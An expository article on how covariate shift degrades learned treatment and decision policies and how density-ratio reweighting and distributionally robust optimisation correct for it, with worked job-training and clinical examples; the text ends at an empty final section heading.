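# Covariate shift in learned decision policies: how changed inputs degrade them, and how reweighting and robust optimisation correct for it

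## Decision policies, historical records and covariate shift

A decision policy is a rule that takes the facts about a case and returns an action. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) gives three examples of decisions that need one: which patients a doctor should refer for a risky operation, which customers a company should give an offer, and which restaurants a city should inspect. Organisations can learn such rules from records of their past decisions and then apply them to new cases. Covariate shift occurs when the new cases have a different mix of characteristics (also called covariates or inputs) from the recorded cases, but a case with given characteristics still responds to each action as it did before. For instance, a hospital's new patients may be older than those in its records, while seventy-year-olds still respond to a drug as they did in the past.

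Most theory of policy learning assumes that the learning sample comes from the same population that will live under the policy. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), which reviews the work in econometrics, lists this among the field's implicit assumptions. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) similarly criticises the usual guarantees for holding only under the distribution that generated the data. There are two families of correction. Someone who has a sample of the future inputs can reweight the records to resemble it. Without such a sample, one can use distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the policy that performs best in the worst case across a range of plausible populations.

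### What a historical record holds

Each record contains the inputs x, the action a, and the outcome y that followed. In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference*, Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016) describe health records in which the inputs are laboratory tests and past diagnoses, the action is one of two existing diabetes drugs, and the outcome is blood sugar. Every patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under one drug and Y(1) under the other, but the records contain only the outcome under the drug the patient took. Giving the patient the other drug later does not reveal the missing outcome, because by then the patient is no longer in the same state.

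Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only what the chosen machine pays. It makes learning a policy harder than learning to classify pictures, because a picture labelled "cat" comes with the right answer, while a treatment record gives only the outcome of the action taken, not whether the alternative would have gone better.

Estimating the missing outcome requires similar cases that received the other action, so it matters how past actions were chosen. The past policy, π_b(a|x), is the probability with which past practice gave action a to a case with inputs x. Experimenters set this probability in a randomised trial, and a website's engineers can often look it up, but hospital records don't include it. Johansson and colleagues point out that less affluent patients may consider a drug's price when richer patients do not.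 If the richer patients are also healthier, a raw comparison of outcomes will make the more expensive drug look better than it is.

### Policies, value and regret

A new policy π(a|x) likewise gives each action a probability for each x, and a deterministic policy uses only the probabilities 0 and 1. When there are two actions, action 1 usually means treating (or lending, or showing the advert) and action 0 means not doing so.

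The learner usually has to choose a policy that meets practical constraints. Budgets cap the number of people treated, and fairness requirements may allow only some inputs, such as test scores or income. Athey and Wager add that emergency medical staff may need a simple decision tree that they can apply in the field. The policies that meet these constraints form the policy class, Π. Typical classes are linear rules, which treat a case when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and shallow decision trees.

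The value of a policy is the average outcome that it would produce in a stated population. For a population whose inputs follow the distribution q,

$$V_q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]\Big].$$

The subscript is there because the same rule can be worth more in one place than in another. The treatment effect, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x], is the expected gain from treating a case with inputs x. With two actions the value becomes

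$$V_q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q[Y(0)]+\mathbb{E}_q[\pi(1\mid x)\,\tau(x)].$$

The term E_q[Y(0)] is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on τ and q. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the learner can use any rule, the best one treats exactly those cases with τ(x) ≥ 0. A restricted class of policies may not contain that rule.

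Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one in its class, with both values taken in the same population:

$$\text{Regret}_q(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}V_q(\pi')-V_q(\pi).$$

Suppose a training course raises yearly earnings by 400 for the long-term unemployed, who make up half the applicants, and lowers them by 200 for everyone else. Training everybody yields an average gain of 100 per applicant, and training only the long-term unemployed yields 200. Training everybody therefore has a regret of 100 if the policy class contains both rules, but zero if the class offers only "all" or "none", even though it harms half the applicants. Opocher suggests interpreting regret as the compensation a policymaker would owe if they paid every wrongly assigned person the size of the effect. Here half the applicants would each receive 200, which is again an average of 100 per applicant.

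### Covariate shift and its neighbours

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, write the problem as a pair of products. The historical records come from

$$p(x)\,\pi_b(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a),$$

and the future cases, once the new policy is in force, from

$$q(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a).$$

Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while p(y|x,a), the distribution of outcomes given inputs and action, stays fixed. The density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures the change. Where r(x) = 3, cases of that kind are three times as common in the future as in the records. An example comes from *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026), where the consumers a firm can sample differ from its target market in demographics, past purchases and price sensitivity. A firm that ignores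 these differences applies findings about the people it could reach to a market with a different mix of people.

A change of policy alters only the middle factor, from π_b to π. For example, a clinic might keep the same patients but replace its doctors' habits with a written rule. Every attempt to learn a better rule from old records involves this change, and the action weight w(a,x) = π(a|x)/π_b(a|x) measures it. Covariate shift is an additional change, in the distribution of x.

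Some authors, including Johansson and colleagues, also use "covariate shift" for a difference in inputs between cases that received different actions. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) applies the term to the gap between the treated cases and a target population. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) derives its "covariate shift weights" from the propensity score, which is the past policy's probability of treating. In that sense, a single, unchanging population has covariate shift whenever doctors treat old and young patients at different rates, whereas in the sense used here it has none, and w accounts for the whole difference.

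Label shift is the reverse case, in which the distribution of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays the same. For example, more people have influenza in winter, but it produces the same symptoms as in summer. Someone with a cough is therefore more likely to have influenza in winter, so the probability of the outcome given the inputs has changed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the outcome. This assumption usually suits decision problems better than label shift, because the inputs are facts that precede both the action and its result.

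Under concept shift, p(y|x,a) changes. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, give the example of similar groups of customers who want different product features in developed and emerging markets. They also note that an analyst can detect a covariate shift from a sample of inputs from the new market and correct for it directly, but cannot tell from inputs alone that the same people now respond differently.

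A single real change can involve both covariate shift and concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift in lending, and a sudden change in the economy as an example of concept shift. But if prices rise along with wages, a borrower on a given income can afford less than before and may repay less reliably, which would also change p(y|x,a).

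Notation varies between papers. Kato and colleagues use ρ for the historical records' share of the combined sample, while Mandal uses it for the size of an uncertainty set. Wang and colleagues use δ for the size of an uncertainty set, while Opocher uses it for a decision rule. Liu and colleagues use q for a sample share. Here each symbol has one meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p(x)$ | Distribution of inputs in the historical records |
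| $q(x)$ | Distribution of inputs in the future population |
| $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ | Density ratio |
| $\pi_b(a\mid x)$ | Past policy |
| $w(a,x)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_b(a\mid x)$ | Action weight |
| $\tau(x)$ | Treatment effect |
| $\delta$ | Radius of the uncertainty set in robust optimisation: how far the future distribution may lie from the historical one |

### What the corrections assume

Four assumptions connect the records to the future population. Two of them concern only the records.

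*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among cases with the same x, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. The condition fails, for example, when a doctor gives the stronger drug to patients who look frail but does not record their frailty. A randomised trial meets the condition by design. With historical records, the analyst has to argue that the inputs include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

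*Overlap in actions* means that past practice gave every relevant action some chance of being chosen at every input x. Wang and colleagues require π_b(a|x) ≥ ε for some ε above zero. Johansson and colleagues warn that if almost no men in the records received a drug, any estimate of how men respond to it is highly prone to error. A hospital that has never operated on anyone over eighty has no records of how such patients fare after surgery, so it cannot learn from its own data whether to operate on them.

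*Overlap in inputs* applies the same idea to people instead of actions. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, require that the future population contain no kind of case that is absent from the records, so p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. This rules out learning from adults and then treating children. The records may still include kinds of case that no longer occur, because these get a weight of zero, but reweighting cannot make up for missing records. Kato and colleagues make the stronger assumption that r(x) has an upper bound, which also excludes cases that are common in the future population but extremely rare in the records.

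The remaining assumption is *the same effects given inputs*, which Liu and colleagues call transportability. Once x is known, the potential outcomes do not depend on which population a case comes from. This is the "fixed" part of the definition of covariate shift, and it rules out concept shift. Mo and colleagues observe that their method needs only τ(x) to stay the same. Suppose that everyone in a new region earns 1,000 more than people with the same inputs elsewhere, with or without the training course. An analyst using the old outcomes would underestimate every policy's value by 1,000 but still rank the policies correctly.

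The learner can largely check overlap by comparing the records with a sample of future inputs. The other assumptions are harder to test. Ruling out confounding would require the missing potential outcomes, and confirming equal effects would require outcomes from the future population, which the learner generally lacks when choosing the policy.

### Where the shift comes from

Eligibility rules for clinical trials are a well-documented source of covariate shift. Mo and colleagues use ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments in which 368 of the 2,139 participants were women. They cite an earlier finding that many trials by the group that ran ACTG 175 had entry criteria that excluded between 28% and 68% of the women in a cohort regarded as representative of HIV-positive women in the United States. The imbalance could matter for choosing a treatment. The average change in CD4 count (a measure of immune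 cells) differed between two of the trial's regimens by −8.97 for men and −1.39 for women, though the figure for women is imprecise because only 180 women received either regimen.

Trials for other diseases exclude patients on a similar scale to HIV trials. *Most of moderate to severe ulcerative colitis patients in academic clinical practice* reports that 42.7% of patients with this bowel disease qualified for at least one trial. *The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia* reports that Efthimiou and colleagues (2024) applied the criteria of 53 trials to Finnish and Swedish registries and found about 79% of patients with schizophrenia ineligible. Standard criteria in schizophrenia trials exclude everyone with an active substance use disorder or current suicidality. Such rules break overlap in inputs, because they leave some kinds of patients out of the records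 entirely rather than just making them rare.

Rolling out a policy to a new region has a similar effect, even when nobody is excluded. Governments design welfare programmes in one set of counties and deploy them in others, and Mandal bases an experiment on this pattern, using California's GAIN welfare-to-work programme. Covariate shift can also occur together with other differences between places. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, used job-training programmes at some locations to predict the effect of a programme at another. Among people with some work history, adjusting for earlier earnings and personal characteristics removed various differences between the sites' untrained control groups. Differences between the programmes remained, and Hotz and colleagues surmised that the sites had offered different services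 under the same name. Reweighting people cannot correct for a difference in services, because it changes the mix of people and not the action they receive.

Populations also change over time in one place. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used model for detecting sepsis because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a changed mix of patients as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of staff and beds. The episode therefore suggests covariate shift but does not prove it, and a new disease may well have changed what a given set of vital signs meant.

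Earlier decisions can also cause covariate shift. A bank that learns a lending rule from its repayment records learns only from people it approved, but applies the rule to everyone who applies. Here p describes past borrowers and q describes all applicants, who will generally look riskier. If the bank also kept records of the people it rejected, the same problem appears as a lack of overlap in actions (known as selective labels), since no rejected applicant had a loan to repay.

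## How a change in inputs makes a learned policy worse

Covariate shift does not always harm a policy. Mo and colleagues point out that if the treatment effect τ(x) is known and the policy can be any rule, the best policy for the historical population is also the best for every future population. A shift can therefore increase regret only when τ(x) is unknown or the choice of rules is restricted.

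### Why the best unrestricted rule stays the same

Without the constant term E_q[Y(0)], a policy's value is its gain over treating nobody. Since π(1|x) lies between 0 and 1,

$$V_q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q[\pi(1\mid x)\,\tau(x)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[\max(\tau(x),0)].$$

The rule "treat when τ(x) is positive" reaches this upper limit and does not depend on q, so it is best for every q.

A doctor who knows the right drug for each kind of patient does not need to know how many patients of each kind to expect. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, proves a more general version for any number of actions and for restricted policy classes that contain one of the best unrestricted rules. The learner can then give each kind of case any positive weight without changing which policies in the class are best.

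Kallus's retargeting method deliberately changes the training population by giving more weight to cases for which past practice often chose each action, because the records are most informative there. Kallus tested it in simulations with linear rules, on future inputs that kept the historical distribution, moved towards the centre or moved outwards. When a linear rule was the best possible, retargeting cut regret by about a factor of ten. When it was not, retargeting still helped with moderate samples, but in very large samples its regret stopped falling and ended slightly above that of a standard method.

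With limited data, the choice of training population also matters because a learner finds the best rule faster on some populations than on others. Kallus (2020), in *Rejoinder*, reran simulations that commentators on retargeting had designed. Retargeting had higher average regret than ordinary training in one simulation (0.012 against 0.005) and lower average regret in another (0.007 against 0.033).

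### Restricted classes make compromises

Organisations rarely let a policy learner choose from all possible rules, and within a restricted class, one choice often determines how several kinds of case are treated. The learner then has to trade gains for some people against losses for others, based on how often each kind of case appears in the historical data.

Suppose an employment agency offers job training whose net benefit depends on how long a person has been unemployed.

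| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit per person | +2 | −2 | +3 |
| Historical share | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Future share | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agency allows only threshold rules, which offer training to everyone who has been unemployed for at least a certain time. The average gain per person under each policy is as follows.

| Policy | Historical value | Future value |
|---|---|---|
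| Offer to all | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Offer to medium and long | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Offer to long only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Offer to nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to short and long (not a threshold rule) | 1.5 | 1.1 |

"Offer to all" is the best threshold rule in the historical population, where its value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. In the future population its value falls to −0.1, so the agency would do better to close the programme, and better still to train only the long-term unemployed. The unrestricted rule, which trains both the short-term and the long-term unemployed, is best in both populations.

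"Offer to all" and "long only" treat the long-term unemployed identically and differ only for the other two groups. The value of "offer to all" exceeds that of "long only" by 2 × (short share − medium share), so "offer to all" is better whenever the short-term unemployed outnumber the medium-term. The long-term group grows the most, from 0.1 to 0.3, but doesn't affect this choice. If the future shares had been 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the population would have changed even more, yet "offer to all" would have remained the best threshold rule, with 2.3 against 2.1. A shift does damage when it reverses the balance among the cases on which the permitted rules disagree, so the distance between two populations is a poor guide to the harm.

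Mandal warns that a policy optimal for the historical population may perform arbitrarily badly after a shift. An altered version of the job-training example shows how. In this version, the medium-term unemployed make up only 1% of the records and the short-term 89%, and each medium-term person loses 100 from training instead of 2. "Offer to all" is still the best threshold rule for the historical population, because so few people suffer the loss. With the future shares in the table, the average loss would be about 59 per person.

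A restriction on which inputs the policy may use has a similar effect. Suppose training has an effect of +4 on young people without a degree and −2 on young people with one, and the agency may consider age but not education. If half of the young have degrees, the average effect on them is +1 and the agency should train them, but if three quarters have degrees, the average is −0.5 and the agency should not train them. This happens even if the policy can depend on age in any way, because the effect at a given age is an average over education and changes with the share of people who have degrees.

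A budget also makes the best rule depend on the mix of applicants. If the agency can train only 30% of applicants, it should take the long-term unemployed first. In the historical population, that leaves places for some of the short-term unemployed, but in the future population it leaves none.

According to the abstract of *Robust sample weighting to facilitate individualized treatment rule learning*, a treatment rule is harder to generalise to a new population than an average effect because the rule comes from a restricted class that may not contain the truly optimal rule.

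### A harder population or a worse policy

A policy's value can fall after a shift even if nobody could have chosen a better policy. For a learned policy π̂, the fall splits into parts:

$$V_p(\hat\pi)-V_q(\hat\pi)=\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_p(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_q(\pi)\Big]+\text{Regret}_q(\hat\pi)-\text{Regret}_p(\hat\pi).$$

The term in brackets measures how much less the best permitted policy can achieve in the future population. The rest is the increase in regret, which a better choice of policy could have avoided.

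The value of "offer to all" falls by 1.0, from 0.9 to −0.1. The best threshold rule has a value of 0.9 in both populations, so the bracket is zero and the entire fall is regret. The unrestricted rule has no regret in either population, but its value falls by 0.4, from 1.5 to 1.1, because the future population contains fewer people who benefit from training.

An organisation that watches only average outcomes cannot tell these cases apart, because those outcomes also depend on what would have happened without treatment. If a hospital's patients become older, its results may worsen even under the best possible policy. But average outcomes may improve while regret grows, if the new population would have done well anyway.

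### A shift between two normal populations

Mo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which follow independent normal distributions with variance 1. Both have a mean of zero in the historical population. The treatment effect is

$$\tau(x)=x_2-x_1^3+2x_1,$$

so the boundary between people who benefit and people who do not is a curve, while the policy class contains only straight-line boundaries. In the future population both means are higher. The text of the paper gives them as (1.47, 1.69) and the figure as (1.47, 1.96). The second pair is probably right, since the paper's later simulations use means of 1.469 and 1.958.

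A policy's score in the example is twice its gain over assigning treatment by coin flip, so a score of zero means the policy does no better than chance. Relative regret is how far a policy's score falls below that of the best linear rule for the population in question, as a percentage of the best rule's score. Mo and colleagues drew 10,000 cases to fit the rules and another 100,000 to evaluate them.

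| Linear rule | Historical score (relative regret) | Future score (relative regret) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the historical population | 0.9982 (0%) | 0.2927 (94.49%) |
| Chosen by Mo and colleagues' robust method | 0.6253 (37.36%) | 4.8230 (9.16%) |
| Best for the future population | not reported | 5.3096 (0%) |

Mo and colleagues caution that scores are comparable within one population but not between the two. In the first row, the fall from 0.9982 to 0.2927 understates the loss, because the best attainable score has risen above 5 and the historical rule misses almost all of this much larger possible gain.

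The formula for τ explains the failure. In the historical population, the average treatment effect is zero, and the best linear rule, roughly "treat when x₂ exceeds 0.47x₁", treats half the people. In the future population, x₁ is usually well above zero, so its cube dominates the formula and lowers the average effect to about −2.7. The historical rule still treats more than four fifths of the people there. Even treating nobody would score about 2.7. Mo and colleagues add that the future population has many more people in the region where the historical rule errs, and that each error there tends to lower the score more.

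A larger simulation by Mo and colleagues uses ten inputs and 1,000 records, and the learner has to estimate the treatment effects. Without a shift, the ordinary linear rule achieved about 95% of the best linear score. Raising the mean of either x₁ or x₂ alone to 1.958 reduced this to about 90%, but raising both reduced it to 17%. Testing changes in one input at a time would therefore have made the rule look fairly safe. Under the worst shift that Mo and colleagues tried, relative regret was 108%, which means the rule did worse than a coin flip.

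### Outcome models err most where records were rare

Even if every rule is allowed, the problem remains when the learner has to estimate τ(x). Many learners fit a model of the outcomes and treat whenever the predicted effect is positive. Kallus explains that the best fit of a linear model depends on the distribution of the inputs unless the model has the right form. With the wrong form, fitting reduces errors on common cases even if that leaves large errors on rare ones.

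Suppose the employment agency drops its threshold requirement but models the benefit of training as a linear function of duration, coded 1, 2 and 3. With unlimited historical data, least squares gives the following predictions.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | +2 | −2 | +3 |
| Prediction | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Size of error | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Historical share | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

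The error is larger for rarer groups. The agency would train the short-term and medium-term unemployed and turn away the long-term unemployed, who benefit most. This policy has a value of 0.6 in the historical population and −1.0 in the future population. A line fitted to the future population would slope upwards instead of downwards, and the agency would train only the long-term unemployed, for a value of 0.9.

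A more flexible model can avoid this by estimating each group separately, but then it has little data on the rare groups. For example, a randomised trial might have 1,000 records and train half of each group. If outcomes varied between similar people with a standard deviation of 10, the estimated benefit would have a standard error of about 0.8 for the 600 short-term unemployed and 2.0 for the 100 long-term unemployed. The estimate for the long-term group would have roughly a 7% chance of having the wrong sign. That mistake would lower the average benefit per applicant by 0.3 in the historical population and 0.9 in the future one.

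The density ratio r(x) accounts for the threefold increase. When the class allows every rule, a deterministic policy's regret is the sum of its mistakes:

$$\text{Regret}_q(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[|\tau(x)|\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi\text{ errs at }x\}\big]=\mathbb{E}_p\big[r(x)\,|\tau(x)|\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi\text{ errs at }x\}\big].$$

If a kind of case becomes three times as common, mistakes on it add three times as much regret. So if r(x) never exceeds 3, the future regret of an unrestricted policy can be at most three times its historical regret. This bound does not hold when regret is measured against the best policy in a restricted class. Measured against the best threshold rule, "offer to all" had zero historical regret but a future regret of 1.0.

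Kallus describes the same weakness within a single population, between cases that received different actions. A parametric model (one with a fixed form, such as a line) extrapolates from regions with many records to regions with few, while a flexible model has little data to learn from in those sparse regions. A covariate shift makes this worse if it moves the population towards cases that seldom received one of the actions. For example, a hospital may have treated many old patients but given the stronger drug to almost none of them. If its future patients are mostly old, its decisions will depend on the drug's effect on old patients, about which it has little data.

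### Cases that the records do not contain

More records of the same kind reduce a flexible model's errors, but they cannot help with a type of case that never appears in them. Suppose that 20% of future applicants are school leavers who have never had a job, and that the agency has no records of such people. The effect of training on each of them might be +5 or −5, and the historical data would be the same either way. The agency adds 1.0 to its regret if it trains them and the effect is −5, or if it turns them away and the effect is +5. Choosing by coin flip guarantees an expected regret of 0.5 from this group in both situations, and no method can guarantee less without further information.

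"Treat when τ(x) is positive" is still the best rule for the school leavers, but the agency cannot apply it. A learned policy will still return an answer for them, without any warning that no evidence supports it. A threshold rule will classify them by duration, and a linear model will extrapolate to them.

The same gap arises when the records include a kind of person who never received one of the actions. Oliver Dukes and Stijn Vansteelandt, commenting on Kallus's work, suggested concentrating on cases where doctors' choices had varied. Kallus agrees that a treatment doctors choose overwhelmingly is most likely, though not guaranteed, to be a good one. That is some reason to keep to past practice where the records contain no alternative, but it doesn't help with the school leavers, for whom there is no past practice. Mo and colleagues also caution that no method can be expected to perform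 well if the future population differs greatly from the historical one.

### The wrong estimate selects the wrong policy

Organisations often choose between finished policies, perhaps from two suppliers, by estimating what each would have achieved on past cases. This is called off-policy evaluation, because the records come from a different policy. The estimates can mislead the buyer if future cases differ from past ones, even when the suppliers used excellent methods.

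Kato and colleagues describe three standard estimators. Inverse probability weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by the action weight w(a,x) and averages the results. The direct method averages the predictions of an outcome model. The doubly robust estimator combines the two and converges to the right answer if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. In their standard form, all three estimate value in the historical population. Kato and colleagues show that after a covariate shift they are not consistent for the future value, meaning that they do not in general converge to it even with unlimited records. Double robustness does not prevent this, because it protects against a mistake in one of the models and the estimator still averages over the wrong population.

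In the job-training example, a perfect estimate from historical data would put "offer to all" at 0.9 and "long only" at 0.3, but their future values are −0.1 and 0.9. More historical records would only make the agency more confident in the wrong choice. The estimate would also mislead an agency that was only deciding whether to run the programme for everyone, because the agency would expect a value of 0.9 and get −0.1. Testing on held-out historical records would not reveal the error, because they have the same mix of people as the rest.

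With a sample of future inputs, the agency can average its predictions over the right people. Mo and colleagues warn that this may still fail, because the estimated treatment effects may not carry over to the new population. With the straight-line model, for example, the average prediction over the future shares is 0.20 for "offer to all" and −0.18 for "long only", so the agency would again wrongly choose to train everyone.

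## Reweighting historical records to match the future population

An employment agency that fits its predictions to past applicants can choose badly even if it averages those predictions over future applicants. Importance weighting changes the fit by weighting each historical record in proportion to the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the input densities for past and future applicants. A kind of applicant who will be three times as common therefore counts three times as much. Estimating r(x) requires a sample of future inputs but not their outcomes.

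### The weighting identity

Suppose a learner wants to know the future average of some loss ℓ(x, y), such as the squared error of a prediction. Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x,y)]=\int q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dx\,dy=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dx\,dy=\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)\,\ell(x,y)].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), so it relies on overlap in inputs. The identity holds for the outcomes of one action at a time, or for all records if the rule for choosing actions stays the same. Reweighting for a policy that chooses actions differently also requires the action weights w(a,x).

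Statisticians had long used such ratios to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied them to covariate shift. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023), Shimodaira showed that the weights matter when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. An unweighted fit then converges to the best line for the historical population, whereas weighting makes it converge to the best line for the future population.

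In the job-training example, the density ratios for the short-term, medium-term and long-term unemployed are 1/6, 2 and 3. Multiplying each group's historical share by its ratio and its benefit from training gives "offer to all" a weighted historical average of

$$0.6\times\tfrac16\times 2+0.3\times 2\times(-2)+0.1\times 3\times 3=-0.1,$$

which is the policy's future value.

To fit a model f, the learner replaces the expectation with an average over the n records and minimises

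$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Without weights, the straight-line model of the benefit leads the agency to turn away the people who gain most from training. With weights, the model predicts benefits of −2.5, −0.5 and +1.5 for the three groups. The agency then trains only the long-term unemployed, and the policy's future value rises from −1.0 to 0.9. The weighted line still fits the benefits poorly, but weighting has moved the error to the short-term unemployed, who will be rare. The prediction for them is now off by 4.5 instead of 0.6.

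### Estimating the ratio from two samples of inputs

With three groups, the agency can estimate the ratio for each group by counting its members in each sample and dividing. With many inputs, hardly any two cases are alike, so the learner needs a model to estimate the ratio. Modelling p and q separately and then dividing is risky, because a small error in p(x) becomes a large error in the ratio wherever p(x) is close to zero. Most methods therefore estimate r(x) directly.

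One approach is to train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. The learner pools n historical inputs with m future inputs, labels them z = 0 and z = 1, and fits a model of the probability that z = 1 given x. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with inputs x comes from the future sample are m q(x) / (n p(x)). Rearranging gives

$$\hat r(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{\hat P(z=1\mid x)}{1-\hat P(z=1\mid x)}.$$

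For example, the agency might have 1,000 records, 100 of them for long-term unemployed people, and a list of 500 future applicants, 150 of whom are long-term unemployed. In the pooled data, 150 of the 250 long-term unemployed people are future applicants, a probability of 0.6. The odds are 1.5, and multiplying by 1,000/500 gives r = 3.

The classifier has to estimate probabilities accurately, not just guess the right sample most of the time. With samples of equal size, a rise in the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. The form of the classifier also matters, because logistic regression on the raw inputs assumes that r(x) is the exponential of a linear function. This is correct for two normal populations that differ only in their means, but not if one is also more spread out. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application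 to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, note that theory for the classifier method typically relies on a strong assumption of this kind about the shape of r(x).

Kernel mean matching looks for weights β₁, …, βₙ that make the records resemble the future sample. It minimises

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i\,\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2,$$

where x′₁, …, x′ₘ are the future inputs and φ(x) is a list of features of a case. If the only feature were age, the weights would match the average age but might leave far too few people at either extreme. The method therefore uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are and that stands in for a very long, even infinite, list of features. When the averages of all those features agree, so do the distributions. The learner never has to write out the list, because multiplying out the square leaves only similarities between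 pairs of cases. The result is a weight for each record, with no formula for r(x) at other inputs.

Least-squares importance fitting does produce a formula. It looks for the function r̂ with the smallest squared distance from r in the historical population, which is

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat r(x)-r(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[\hat r(x)^2]-\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)\,\hat r(x)]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)^2].$$

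The last term is the same for every candidate r̂. The middle term contains the unknown r, but by the weighting identity it equals E_q[r̂(x)], which a sample of future inputs can estimate. The learner therefore minimises

$$J(\hat r)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\hat r(x_i)^2-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat r(x'_j).$$

The first term pushes r̂ down at the recorded inputs, and the second pushes it up where future cases lie. If r̂ has a separate value for each group of job seekers, the minimising value for each group is its future share divided by its historical share, which again gives 1/6, 2 and 3. With many inputs, r̂ is usually a weighted sum of simple functions, with a penalty to keep it smooth. A related method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), uses the same two samples but a different measure of distance between distributions.

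### What the weights cost

Weighting makes estimates noisier because it relies heavily on a few records. Suppose outcomes vary around their expected values with variance σ² for every kind of case. In a plain average of n outcomes, this noise has variance σ²/n. Weighting multiplies each record's noise by r(x), so the variance becomes σ²E_p[r(x)²]/n. An unweighted sample from the future population would be equally noisy if its size were

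$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)^2]}.$$

This is the effective sample size. Since r(x) averages 1 in the historical population, E_p[r²] equals 1 plus the variance of the weights. In the job-training example,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r^2]=0.6\times\tfrac1{36}+0.3\times 4+0.1\times 9\approx 2.12,$$

so 1,000 records are worth about 472. The 600 records of short-term unemployed people have a combined weight of only 100, while the 100 records of long-term unemployed people have a combined weight of 300.

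The formula is approximate because noise may differ between groups, but the same quantity appears in more general theory. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth, flexible curves by penalising roughness. The error bound for a weighted version depends on the number of records, n, through E_p[r²]/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

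A shift that looks moderate can reduce the effective sample size to a small fraction of the number of records. In Mo and colleagues' illustration, two inputs have variance 1 and their means move from zero to about 1.47 and 1.96. For normal distributions with equal variances, E_p[r²] is the exponential of the squared distance between the means, which here is e⁶, or about 400. The illustration's 10,000 cases would therefore have an effective sample size of about 25.

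The largest possible weight is a poor guide to how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size. Ma and colleagues give the example of a single input with mean zero whose variance is 0.9 in the records and 1 in the future. The ratio r(x) grows without limit as x moves away from zero, yet E_p[r²] is only about 1.006, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 994. But if the historical variance were 0.5 or less, E_p[r²] would be infinite.

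In practice, learners estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. This estimate can be too high if the records omit rare cases with large weights. In the two-input example, the cases that contribute most to E_p[r²] lie almost five standard deviations from the historical mean. A sample of 10,000 records would probably contain none of them, and the estimate would then exceed the true effective sample size.

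### Clipping, flattening and averaging

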